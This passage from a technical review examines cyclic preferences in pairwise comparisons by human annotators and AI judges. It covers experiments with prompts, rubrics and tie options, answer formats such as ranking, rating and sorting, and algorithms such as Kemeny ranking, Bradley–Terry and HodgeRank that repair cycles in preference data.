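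Hou and colleagues found something similar with four other AI judges. At least 97% of decisions stayed the same when they added a sentence telling the judges to disregard length, and at least 84% did when they asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding.

The standard Sage prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict. Feng and colleagues also tested a version that asked for the verdict alone. On the easy set, most judges were less consistent without explanations. On the hard set, the results were mixed. Qwen3-30B's violation score rose by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell by 26%.

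For Qwen3-30B, the whole increase came from conflicts within pairs. Contradictions between pairs fell from about 0.24 changes per question with explanations to 0.05 without them. For this judge, as in the rubric experiment, more stable answers to individual pairs came with more contradictions between pairs. But DeepSeek-V3 improved on both measures without explanations, so the pattern is not general.

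### Six prompts for an older judge

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of instructions more directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counting inconsistent triples under six different prompts. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo (a model from 2023), compared how three models of similar ability responded to each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval.

GPT-4-Turbo compared every pair four times, twice in each presentation order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities it assigned to each answer. They counted inconsistent triples in two ways. First, they treated any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so this count includes triples in which a tie conflicts with a preference. Second, they treated only an average of exactly 50% as a tie, so most inconsistent triples in this count should be true cycles unless the judge can declare ties itself.

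The checklist was a set of yes/no questions, usually two to eight, that GPT-4-Turbo had written for each instruction. According to the judge's prompt, a response is better the more of these requirements it meets.

| Prompt | Pairs with the same preference in both orders | Inconsistent triples, counting near-ties | Inconsistent triples, exact ties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 60% | 68 | 23 |
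| Direct choice with checklist | 59% | 64 | 23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning with checklist | 68% | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning with tie option | 61% | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning with checklist and tie option | 58% | 193 | 139 |

#### The checklist

With the checklist, the number of inconsistent cases fell from 68 to 64, and the second count did not change. Xu and colleagues call this a slight reduction in inconsistency, but the difference is small enough to be chance. When the judge reasoned step by step, adding the checklist increased both counts.

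Choosing by the checklist count should have prevented cycles, because the number of requirements a response meets doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. But responses from similar models often meet the same requirements. If both pass all five items, the counts are tied, and without a tie option the judge has to choose on some other basis. Xu and colleagues likewise suggest that the checklists were too coarse to capture subtle differences. The judge could also ignore the list, since the prompt didn't require it to answer each question separately.

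#### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to presentation order but more than doubled the number of inconsistent triples. Xu and colleagues think reasoning brings out the judge's own hidden criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. A judge that writes a new argument for every pair may also emphasise accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

Part of the increase may come from how the results are counted. When a judge chooses directly, its probabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and their average can show a slight preference. After writing out an argument, it usually gives one option a probability close to 1. The average of four such verdicts will often be close to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and every two–two split then counts as a tie or is decided by a tiny difference. This would inflate both counts even if the judge's underlying preferences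 had not changed. Checking this explanation would require the individual verdicts.

#### The tie option

The paper concludes that a tie option increases inconsistency, but the result depends on which count is used. Without a checklist, the option lowered the first count from 153 to 144 and raised the second from 47 to 92. The difference probably arises because declared ties produce averages of exactly 50%, which brings clashes between ties and preferences into the second count. Before the option was added, that count left most of these clashes out.

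Hui and Berberich's crowd workers produced fewer true cycles when they had a tie option, but more inconsistencies involving ties. The same may have happened with GPT-4-Turbo, but the published totals don't separate the two kinds of inconsistency, so the results don't show that a tie option creates cycles.

#### Presentation order

Presentation order mattered more than the checklist, which does not stop a judge from favouring whichever response comes first. For 217 of the 805 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences under the direct prompt were the same in both presentation orders for all three pairs. Only one of those 217 instructions had an inconsistent triple, compared with 67 of the other 588.

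GPT-4-Turbo produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent triples when it judged each pair in both orders and the results were averaged than when the order was chosen at random. The reduction was smallest when the three models being compared were of similar ability. Averaging slightly increased inconsistency for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge. Order affected at least one of its comparisons for more than 96% of instructions, so averaging the two orders produced many near-ties.

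The judge and the choice of responses also affected consistency more than the checklist did. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of inconsistent triples, counting near-ties, was 4.0% for responses from three models of very different ability and 8.4% for responses from three similar ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in every case.

#### Effects on model rankings

Xu and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency affects rankings of whole models. Automated benchmarks often rank models by how frequently they beat one fixed opponent. When the researchers ranked 20 models against each possible opponent in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking.

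When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, the models' overall win rates contained no cycles, but they still departed from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, the 50% rate implies that GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o have equal scores, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When the researchers used only one judgement per pair, in a random order, three of the models formed a cycle.

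To address this, they compared every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After an adjustment for response length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on a public leaderboard from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also proposed a tournament that repeatedly matches a new model against opponents with similar scores. Adding a model to a ranking of 20 would take about five matches instead of 20, and in tests the rankings were almost as good.

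### Why the rubric seemed to help more than the checklist

Sage's rubric and the checklist in Xu and colleagues' experiment are similar remedies, since both give the judge a written standard for each prompt. Their results differ, and there are several possible explanations.

One explanation is that the studies measured different things. Sage's scores consist mainly of conflicts between the two presentation orders, which Xu and colleagues averaged out before counting inconsistent triples. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the checklist didn't reduce order effects either. The share of pairs with the same preference in both orders was 60% without the checklist and 59% with it.

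The standards may also have differed in how detailed they were. A rubric can describe degrees of quality, so it can separate two responses that both meet a yes/no checklist requirement. In Sage, the judge also explained its reasoning before deciding and could declare a tie when the rubric did not separate the answers. Explanation alone is not enough, since GPT-4-Turbo did worse when it combined reasoning with a checklist. A newer judge might follow a written standard more reliably, but neither study tested the same rubric on old and new models.

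The two studies' findings on cycles differ less than their headline results suggest. The checklist left the second count at 23, and the estimate from Sage implies that contradictions between pairs increased. Neither study provides good evidence that a written standard without explicit weights reduces cycles, although Sage shows that such a standard can make individual judgements more stable.

### Experiments on people

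AI judges are a poor substitute for people in this kind of test. A model receives the full instructions with each comparison, while a person learns them once, forgets parts and gets tired. People can also ask what an instruction means and remember how they applied it earlier.

Several human studies have varied instructions, training or the design of the task, but none answers the question directly:

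- *Training in a rule.* In the driving game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well people followed a rule, not how many cycles they produced. Both rules gave each stretch of driving a single score, so anyone who followed one perfectly would be transitive.
- *Clearer guidelines.* The annotators in the study of political tweets classified single items, which can't form cycles.
- *Feedback about inconsistency.* Nielsen and Rehbeck let people correct their own inconsistent choices, but between lotteries, not texts.
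- *The tie option.* Hui and Berberich did count cycles, but they varied the possible answers instead of the criteria.

In Tversky's college admissions experiment, students produced many cycles when the criteria were ranked by importance but had no exact weights. No comparison group received exact weights, so the instructions may not have caused the cycles. Sage's human results also can't show whether instructions affect cycles, because Feng and colleagues did not vary the instructions given to the students in their study.

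A direct experiment would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to vague criteria, a threshold rule or a points system, and have each person compare all three pairs in a triple of similar responses. Suppose the points system cut the share of cyclic triples from 9% to 4.5%. An 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level would require about 490 independent triples under each of the two sets of instructions being compared, or 2,940 comparisons in total. At the 10.4 minutes per comparison that Sage's students took on the hard set, this would take about 510 hours.

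The experiment should also measure how closely the judgements match what annotators or users want, since an arbitrary rule could eliminate cycles too.

### Drafting instructions on this evidence

Mathematical arguments support some steps that projects could take, and experiments on AI judges support others. No study has shown that changing the stated criteria reduces cycles in human preferences.

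| Step | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| State trade-offs as points, fixed bands or strict priority, not as gaps between two responses | – | Guarantees an ordering if annotators follow the rule exactly |
| Fix the criteria for a prompt before anyone compares responses | Made one AI judge's answers more stable | May reduce changes of criteria among people |
| Show pairs in both orders and combine the answers | Reduced inconsistent triples for GPT-4-Turbo, but not for GPT-3.5-Turbo | Should help where people favour the first or second response |
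| Train annotators in the rule instead of only rewording the question | Helped people follow a rule in a simple game | Should reduce cycles if the rule itself produces an ordering |
| Ask for reasons | Mixed results for AI judges | Helps a project audit decisions, but may not make them transitive |
| Include complete triples in the practice set | – | Reveals cycles that separate pairs can't show |

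OpenAI's exception illustrates the first step. Suppose "slightly" means one point and "much" means at least two. Then no points system can reproduce the rule for three responses with safety and helpfulness scores of A = (5, 1), B = (4, 3) and C = (3, 5). The rule requires B to beat A and C to beat B, so the drops in safety from 5 to 4 and from 4 to 3 must each count for less than two points of helpfulness. Together they count for less than four, so C, which is four points more helpful than A, must beat A under any points system, but the instructions require A to win.

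Whoever writes the instructions must therefore give up one of these results. They might decide that a drop in safety from level 5 to 4 is tolerable but a drop from 4 to 3 is serious. If safety levels 5, 4 and 3 are worth 10, 8.5 and 3.5 points, and annotators add the helpfulness score, A gets 11, B gets 11.5 and C gets 8.5. B still beats A, as OpenAI intended, and A still beats C, but B now also beats C. For high-stakes prompts, the instructions could keep strict priority for safety.

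Using complete triples would make calibration more informative with almost no extra work, since seven triples require 21 comparisons, about as many as Lv and colleagues' practice set. The project could spread each triple's three comparisons across the session so that annotators are less likely to remember their earlier answers. Seven triples are too few to test one person reliably, because someone who guesses has a 13% chance of giving transitive answers on all of them. But 16 annotators would provide 112 triples, enough to tell whether the project's overall cycle rate is closer to 9% or 25%.

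Preparing the gold labels would also test the instructions, because the people who wrote the instructions would have to apply their rule to all three pairs in each triple. If they reach a cycle after careful discussion, they should change the rule before asking anyone else to follow it.

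## Answer formats that rule out cycles

Some answer formats produce an ordering from every annotator, whatever the instructions say, because they cannot record a cycle. Annotators can rank all the responses in one list, rate each response alone, or compare pairs in a sequence that skips any pair whose result follows from earlier answers. An annotator's preferences may still be cyclic, but these formats prevent the annotator from giving the answers that would reveal the cycle.

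### Ranking and rating

An annotator who compares every pair among six responses to a prompt makes 15 comparisons. Without ties, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of answers, and only 720 (6!) of them correspond to a ranking of the six responses. Someone who guesses every comparison would therefore produce a ranking about one time in 45, while someone asked to rank the responses directly would produce one every time, even by guessing.

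A developer can convert a ranking of six items into 15 comparisons for training, but the annotator may have considered far fewer pairs. The ranking also doesn't show where the annotator clearly preferred one item to the next and where the order was almost arbitrary.

Rating takes only six judgements, and the scores always form an ordering, though on a five-point scale at least two of the six responses must tie. Averaging the ratings also rules out pooled cycles, because the averages are numbers. Ranking gives no such protection, since the majority preferences of several annotators can form a cycle even if each of them submits a ranking. In this example, two of three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A:

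| Annotator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **10** | **8** |

The totals give the ordering B, A, C. But if the third annotator keeps the same ranking and uses more of the scale, giving A, B and C scores of 4, 1 and 5, the totals become 11, 10 and 10, and A wins. Averaging ratings avoids the cycle by relying on how far apart each person's scores are. Those gaps may reflect how a person habitually uses the scale more than how strongly they prefer one option to another.

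### Sorting by successive comparisons

Sorting uses comparisons but chooses each pair in the light of earlier answers. The most efficient method for six responses has three steps:

1. Divide the responses into three pairs and compare the two in each pair. This takes three comparisons.
2. Rank the three winners, which takes at most three more. The response that lost to the lowest winner goes directly below it, so four responses are now in order.
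3. Place the response that lost to the top winner, then the one that lost to the middle winner. In this order, each has at most three responses left to check it against, because it must rank below the winner that beat it. Comparing it with the middle one and then with one of the others settles its place, so this step takes at most four comparisons.

The total is at most ten. No method can guarantee fewer, because nine answers with two options each can distinguish only 512 orderings, and there are 720. The saving grows with the number of responses:

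| Responses | All pairs | Efficient sort, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 |
| 9 | 36 | 19 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 220 |

Amidei describes a simpler version, in which the software skips any pair whose result follows from earlier answers. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, the software records a preference for A over C without asking. Amidei acknowledges that this assumes transitivity instead of testing it, and suggests first checking annotators on a sample of the data and removing those who are inconsistent. The sample should include responses of similar quality, since an annotator who is consistent on easy triples may be inconsistent on close ones.

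If an annotator's preferences really are cyclic, the final ordering depends on which questions come first. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A against B and B against C gives the ordering A, B, C, while starting with B against C and C against A gives B, C, A. Question order also affects the result when a project searches for the best response by elimination.

#### How one mistake spreads

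Skipping pairs also removes the answers that could correct a mistake. Suppose the annotator's true ranking of six responses is A, B, C, D, E, F, and the first three pairs are A–F, B–D and C–E. The annotator accidentally chooses F over A but answers every later question correctly.

1. The winners are F, B and C, which the annotator ranks B, C, F. A lost to F, so the order so far is B, C, F, A.
2. D beats F and loses to C, which gives B, C, D, F, A.
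3. E beats F and loses to D, which gives B, C, D, E, F, A.

The best response, A, is now last. The annotator got eight of nine comparisons right, but five of the 15 pairs are in the wrong order. Four of those five are A against B, C, D and E, pairs the annotator never compared.

If the annotator had compared all 15 pairs, the same mistake would have created four cyclic triples, and reversing that answer would be the only single change that removed all four. The extra comparisons would therefore show that an answer was wrong and which one it was.

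If A is the best of four responses and D is the worst, choosing D over A in the first round could drop A to fourth place. This is the worst case, and people rarely confuse the best response with the worst. A mistake about two neighbours in the true ranking would only swap them.

### Rubric scores and comparisons of legal work

An answer format that rules out cycles can still produce the wrong ordering. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 tasks, such as drafting a reply to a motion or a checklist for a share purchase. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), and the lawyers judged one answer from each level. On some tasks they scored each answer with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, and on others they compared the answers in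 all three possible pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Rubric | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual results that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Comparisons were more accurate on both measures, and each took about 40% as long as scoring one answer. However, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers.

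The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single lawyer. Yang and colleagues calculated them after pooling all the judgements on a task, an average of 17 for each pair of levels. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons put the two levels in the intended order in 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair, so individual accuracy of 67% is enough to explain the high correlation. In a project that collects one judgement per pair, accuracy will probably be closer to 67%.

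Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. On individual criteria, answers from different levels received the same number of points about three quarters of the time, so the rubrics often did not separate them. Ignoring the points that lawyers had deducted for errors made little difference. Averaging scores from more lawyers would make the result more precise, but it can't correct a rubric that measures something other than the intended quality. A different set of rubrics might have done better.

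All eight AI judges that the researchers tested also recovered the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. Among the lawyers, the advantage of comparisons was smallest for those with at least 20 years of experience, who favoured the higher level in 56% of comparisons and 51% of rubric results.

#### The role of length

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Someone who always chose the longer answer without reading either one would therefore have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did overall.

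To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent answer and replaced the weaker one with a new version written at the same quality setting but longer than the excellent answer. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They split the original advantage into two parts with a simple model:

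- before the change, the excellent answer wins 50% + Q + L of the time;
- after the change, it wins 50% + Q − L of the time.

L is the part associated with length, and Q is the rest. The two win rates give L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length. If length were balanced, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time, not far above the rubric's 54.2%. However, the 300 pairs were not a random sample, and length may also have affected the rubric scores. The 95% confidence interval for the share not associated with length is also wide, from 6% to 57%.

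Part of the apparent accuracy of comparisons could therefore come from lawyers using length as a shortcut, which might also explain some of the time saved. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and lengthening a weaker answer may have improved it in other ways.

#### Quality levels made by prompts

Yang and colleagues set the intended order by prompting Claude to write at one of the three levels of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. An experienced lawyer found the resulting differences realistic. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good answers to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. These checks support the labels on average but don't show that every "excellent" answer was better than the "good" one it was paired with.

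All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas real legal work may be thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. This makes the test answers easy to order, since lawyers who weigh the qualities differently should still agree when one answer is better on all six. The researchers also generated answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 again did better with comparisons (58% against 45%), but no lawyers judged those answers.

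Yang and colleagues do not report how often the lawyers' choices were cyclic, but the rate could be calculated from their dataset, because each lawyer who compared answers on a task judged all three pairs of the same three answers. The 1,530 comparisons form 510 complete triples, each from a single expert and with no ties. Earlier studies lack this kind of evidence on AI responses.

### Ratings and comparisons of paintings

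In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same people use both formats on the same items. For their PPaint dataset, 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with 50 paintings and five specialists in each of three categories. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

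The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when experts' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

One reason is that the experts used the rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%, even though everyone had seen reference paintings for each level. Five levels also can't separate 50 paintings, so an expert who used each level ten times would leave 225 of the 1,225 pairs tied.

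The comparisons produced higher agreement but took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took about seven. Each comparison took about as long as a rating, but there were many more comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also converted the ratings into preferences on the same pairs and still found more agreement among the comparisons. This conversion puts the two kinds of answer in the same form but does not equalise the effort spent on them.

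Ratings may compete well with comparisons when the budget is fixed. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and produced a ranking with an average correlation of 0.91 with the full panel's ranking. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours, and the average correlation was 0.86. These correlations don't measure accuracy, because each ranking was judged against the full panel's ranking in the same format. The experts made their comparisons after rating every painting, so familiarity may have helped them with the comparisons.

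#### Leaving pairs out without inferring them

Zhao and colleagues had experts compare 612 of the 1,225 pairs in each category. They left the results for skipped pairs blank, whereas some software fills them in. They chose the pairs so that any two paintings were compared either with each other or with the same third painting, which limits how far one mistake can spread along a chain of comparisons. This takes almost three times as many comparisons as an efficient sort, but the experts could still contradict themselves.

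Between 0.10% and 4.47% of each expert's triples violated transitivity. These rates are low for a subjective task, although the experts could declare ties and judged one named quality at a time. When the researchers tested the half-size design on an AI judge's comparisons, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.986 with those from all 1,225 pairs.

#### Combining the two formats

Comparisons within a category don't show how good its best painting is on the 1-to-5 scale, or how it compares with the best in another category. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings:

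1. They selected a few paintings that the experts had rated most consistently, at levels 2, 3 and 4, to serve as anchors.
2. They estimated a score for every painting with Elo, a system from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each comparison. After each pass through the data, they moved the anchors part of the way back towards their rated levels.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the Elo scores to values between 1 and 5.

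A second statistical method with the same anchors gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.995). Without anchors, the two methods still agreed on the order but differed more in the scores. These results support using ratings to fix the scale, but they are weaker evidence that the order is right, because both methods used the same judgements.

Preference data for language models has a similar gap, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A few ratings could show whether the best of six responses is good or only better than five bad ones.

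### Ties that do not carry over

A sort that infers ties as well as preferences also relies on the assumption that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Theories of preference usually assume this too. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, studied preferences without this assumption because people can't perceive every small difference in value.

The standard example is a row of 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar, the last contains five, and each cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Someone who likes only a little sugar can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last.

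Suppose an annotator notices a difference in quality only if it exceeds one point, and A, B and C are worth 7.2, 6.6 and 6.0 points. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C because they differ by 1.2 points.

The annotator's strict preferences are still transitive. If A beats B by more than one point and B beats C by more than one point, A beats C by more than two. The threshold rule for harmlessness and helpfulness produced cycles because it used a second criterion to decide close pairs. If the annotator calls those pairs ties instead, no cycle can form.

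The format determines what happens to this kind of indifference:

- *Forced choice.* The annotator has to guess between A and B and between B and C but reliably prefers A to C. Both guesses go against the true order a quarter of the time, which creates a cycle. In JudgmentBench, the lawyers had no tie option, and their instructions told them to choose even if it felt like a coin toss.
- *Ties allowed.* The answers contain no cycle, but the ties clash with the preference. Hui and Berberich's crowd workers showed this pattern often.
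- *Whole-number ratings.* Ties always carry over, but rounding decides where they fall. Responses worth 4.4, 3.6 and 3.4 receive 4, 4 and 3. The larger difference disappears and the smaller one remains.

People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In PPaint, the experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used more ties agreed less with the rest of their panel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but some experts may have found the differences too small to judge.

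#### Ties among AI judges

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues traced most of the transitivity violations by AI judges to ties, but many of these ties did not mean the judge was indifferent. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, so a judge that strongly preferred whichever response came first would appear indifferent.

Their main remedy uses the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict. Suppose that when A comes first, a judge gives A a 60% chance of being better, B 30% and a tie 10%. When B comes first, it gives A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10%. The verdicts conflict, so the usual method records a tie. Adding the probabilities across both orders gives A 100 percentage points, B 80 and a tie 20, so A wins.

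For Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, this reduced the share of triples with a violation from 18.3% to 5.5%, averaged over separate judgements of factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Part of the improvement is almost automatic, because removing ties also removes any conflicts between ties and preferences. Even random answers are inconsistent about half as often without ties as with them.

In a separate test of overall quality, the method also raised GPT-4o's agreement with human-checked preferences from 78.7% to 81.5%. But the researchers counted any tie as wrong when the human-checked preference had a winner, so even breaking ties at random would have raised the score. The results show that the probabilities can replace many artificial ties with a usable preference, but not that the judge had a real preference in each case.

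### Forced and found orderings

If an annotator compares all 15 pairs of six responses and the answers fit one ordering, that is good evidence against random guessing, which would produce such a result only 2.2% of the time. An ordering obtained from a ranking, a set of ratings or a sort is no evidence of consistency, because those formats cannot produce a cycle. A project that reports "no cycles" should therefore say whether its answer format allowed them.

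A forced ordering can still be useful, because a project that trains a reward model has to resolve any cycle at some point. An annotator who ranks the responses has read them and can weigh the conflict, whereas an algorithm has only the annotators' recorded preferences to work from. But the ranking doesn't record whether or how the annotator resolved a conflict, so nobody can tell a close decision from an obvious one, or whether the conflict came from flawed instructions or careless reading.

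Asking a few extra questions can recover some of this information. In the sort that put the best response last, the annotator skipped six pairs, and the true preference contradicts the ordering on four of them. Asking about two of the six at random would reveal at least one contradiction 93% of the time if the annotator answers correctly, and would bring the total to 11 comparisons, compared with 15 for every pair. Projects that use rankings or ratings can do the same by asking for a few separate comparisons later in the session.

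A contradiction helps the project choose which responses to show again while the annotator still remembers them. It doesn't prove that the ordering is wrong, because an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of contradicting a correct ordering at least once in two checks.

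## Algorithms that repair cycles after collection

Suppose seven annotators rank three responses. Three of them rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Each ranking contains three comparisons, so there are 21 votes in total:

| Pair | Votes | Majority prefers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 5–2 | A | 3 |
| B or C | 5–2 | B | 3 |
| C or A | 4–3 | C | 1 |

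Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each annotator's own preferences are consistent. Any ordering of the three must overrule at least one of these majorities, and algorithms differ in how they choose which one to overrule.

### Overruling the fewest votes

The Kemeny ranking, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, is the ordering that disagrees with the fewest individual votes. With three responses, there are only six orderings to check:

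| Ordering | Votes overruled on A or B | On B or C | On C or A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, C** | 2 | 2 | 4 | **8** |
| B, C, A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

No ordering can follow all three majorities, which would mean overruling only seven votes. The ordering A, B, C reverses the narrowest majority, C over A, and overrules eight votes. The other two orderings that reverse a single majority each overrule ten.

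For preference graphs, the same problem is to find a minimum feedback arc set. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, and a minimum one has the fewest arrows or the lowest total weight. If each arrow's weight is its margin, the lightest set here is the single arrow C→A, with a weight of 1. If the graph records only which option won each majority, all three arrows count equally and there is no basis for choosing which to delete. A project that plans to repair its data should therefore keep the vote counts.

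The Kemeny ranking is also the ordering most likely to have produced the votes, if a true ordering exists and each vote independently agrees with it with the same probability, above 50%. Here that ranking is A, B, C, which agrees with 13 of the 21 votes, or 62%. At that accuracy, and if all six orderings were equally likely beforehand, A, B, C is the most likely of the six but has only a 43% chance of being the true one. If the annotators want different things, there may be no true ordering.

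#### Why the problem is hard in general

One pairwise preference can belong to many cycles, so the best way to break one cycle depends on how the algorithm breaks the others. Checking every ordering of the responses soon becomes impossible, since 30 responses can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways.

Finding the minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of other problems that have resisted fast solutions. Richard Karp proved this in 1972 by translating another hard problem into it. In the vertex cover problem, the task is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point at one end or both. The translation works as follows:

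1. Replace each point P with an arrow P₁→P₂.
2. Replace each link between two points P and Q with the arrows P₂→Q₁ and Q₂→P₁. Every link now produces a cycle, P₁→P₂→Q₁→Q₂→P₁.
3. Find the fewest arrows whose deletion removes all cycles.

Deleting P₁→P₂ breaks every cycle through P, just as choosing P covers every link that touches it. Deleting a link arrow such as P₂→Q₁ never does better than deleting Q₁→Q₂, because any cycle that uses the first must continue along the second. The smallest number of deletions therefore equals the smallest number of points that cover every link, so a fast way to find the fewest deletions for any preference graph would also solve any vertex cover problem quickly.

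Finding the best ordering is rarely difficult for the responses to a single prompt. Nine responses have only 362,880 orderings, which a computer can check in about a second or less. For somewhat larger sets, an algorithm can find the best ordering of each small subset and use the results to order larger subsets. Twenty responses have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings but only about a million subsets. The problem becomes seriously difficult when a project ranks hundreds of items together, such as whole models.

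#### A greedy shortcut

For large graphs, a common approximation is a method that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993. It builds the ordering from both ends:

1. If no remaining response beats a given response, place it in the next position from the front.
2. If a response beats no remaining response, place it in the next position from the back.
3. If neither kind exists, take the response with the largest total weight of wins minus losses and place it in the next position from the front.
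4. Repeat until every response has a place, then delete all arrows that point backwards.

In the example, A's total is 3 − 1 = 2, B's is 3 − 3 = 0 and C's is 1 − 3 = −2, so A goes first. C then beats none of the remaining items, so it goes last. The resulting order is A, B, C, the same as the exact answer.

The shortcut can delete more preferences than necessary with as few as four responses. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A, all by the same margin. A and B both have two wins and one loss, so the shortcut may start with either. If it starts with A, the ordering is A, B, C, D, and it deletes only D's win over A. If it starts with B, it deletes A's win over B, but the other three responses still form a cycle, so it has to delete a second preference.

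*Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) uses this shortcut for groups of up to eight responses, where it takes less than a millisecond. An exact search would add little to the total time at this size, because eight responses have only 40,320 orderings and the AI judge takes one to ten seconds to compare all the pairs.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

The Kemeny ranking orders the responses but doesn't show how far apart they are. Reward models need scores, and fitting scores to the votes gives both the order and the distances.

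#### Bradley–Terry scores

In the example, A has eight wins (five against B and three against C), B has seven and C has six. If annotators have compared every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry scores always follow the order of win totals. This is because each response's expected number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number, and a higher score means more expected wins.

The fitted scores are 0.19 for A, 0 for B and −0.19 for C. They reproduce the win totals but not the individual results:

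| Result | Share of votes | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 71% | 55% |
| B beats C | 71% | 55% |
| A beats C | 43% | 59% |

The model turns two clear majorities into near ties and reverses the third. A reward model trained only on these 21 votes would be trained toward the same scores, because its loss comes from the same formula. If the three majorities were equally large, all three responses would get the same score, and the model would predict 50% for every pair.

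Fitting finite scores requires some contradiction in the data. If all seven annotators had ranked the responses A, B, C, widening the gaps between the scores would always improve the fit, so the best scores would be infinitely far apart. Finite scores exist only if a chain of individual wins leads from every response to every other. Developers keep the scores finite by stopping training early or penalizing large values.

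Bradley–Terry fitting can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose four annotators rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by four votes to three, and everyone prefers B to C. The majorities form the ordering A, B, C, which is also the Kemeny ranking. But B has ten wins to A's eight, so Bradley–Terry puts B first. Neither ranking is wrong, but Bradley–Terry credits B for its seven wins over C, while the Kemeny ranking counts only the votes that an ordering overrules.

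When Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to an AI judge's comparisons, they counted an 80% preference as 0.8 of a win, which gave more accurate estimates than counting only the winner. Human answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" could be treated similarly, though someone would have to decide what fraction of a win each answer represents.

#### HodgeRank

HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, also fits scores but reports how much of the data they leave unexplained. It chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the margins, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. When every pair has the same number of votes, each response's score is its total margin divided by the number of responses:

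- A: (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (3 − 3)/3 = 0
- C: (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3

Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves a remainder that is the same for every pair and runs around the cycle:

| Pair | Margin | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
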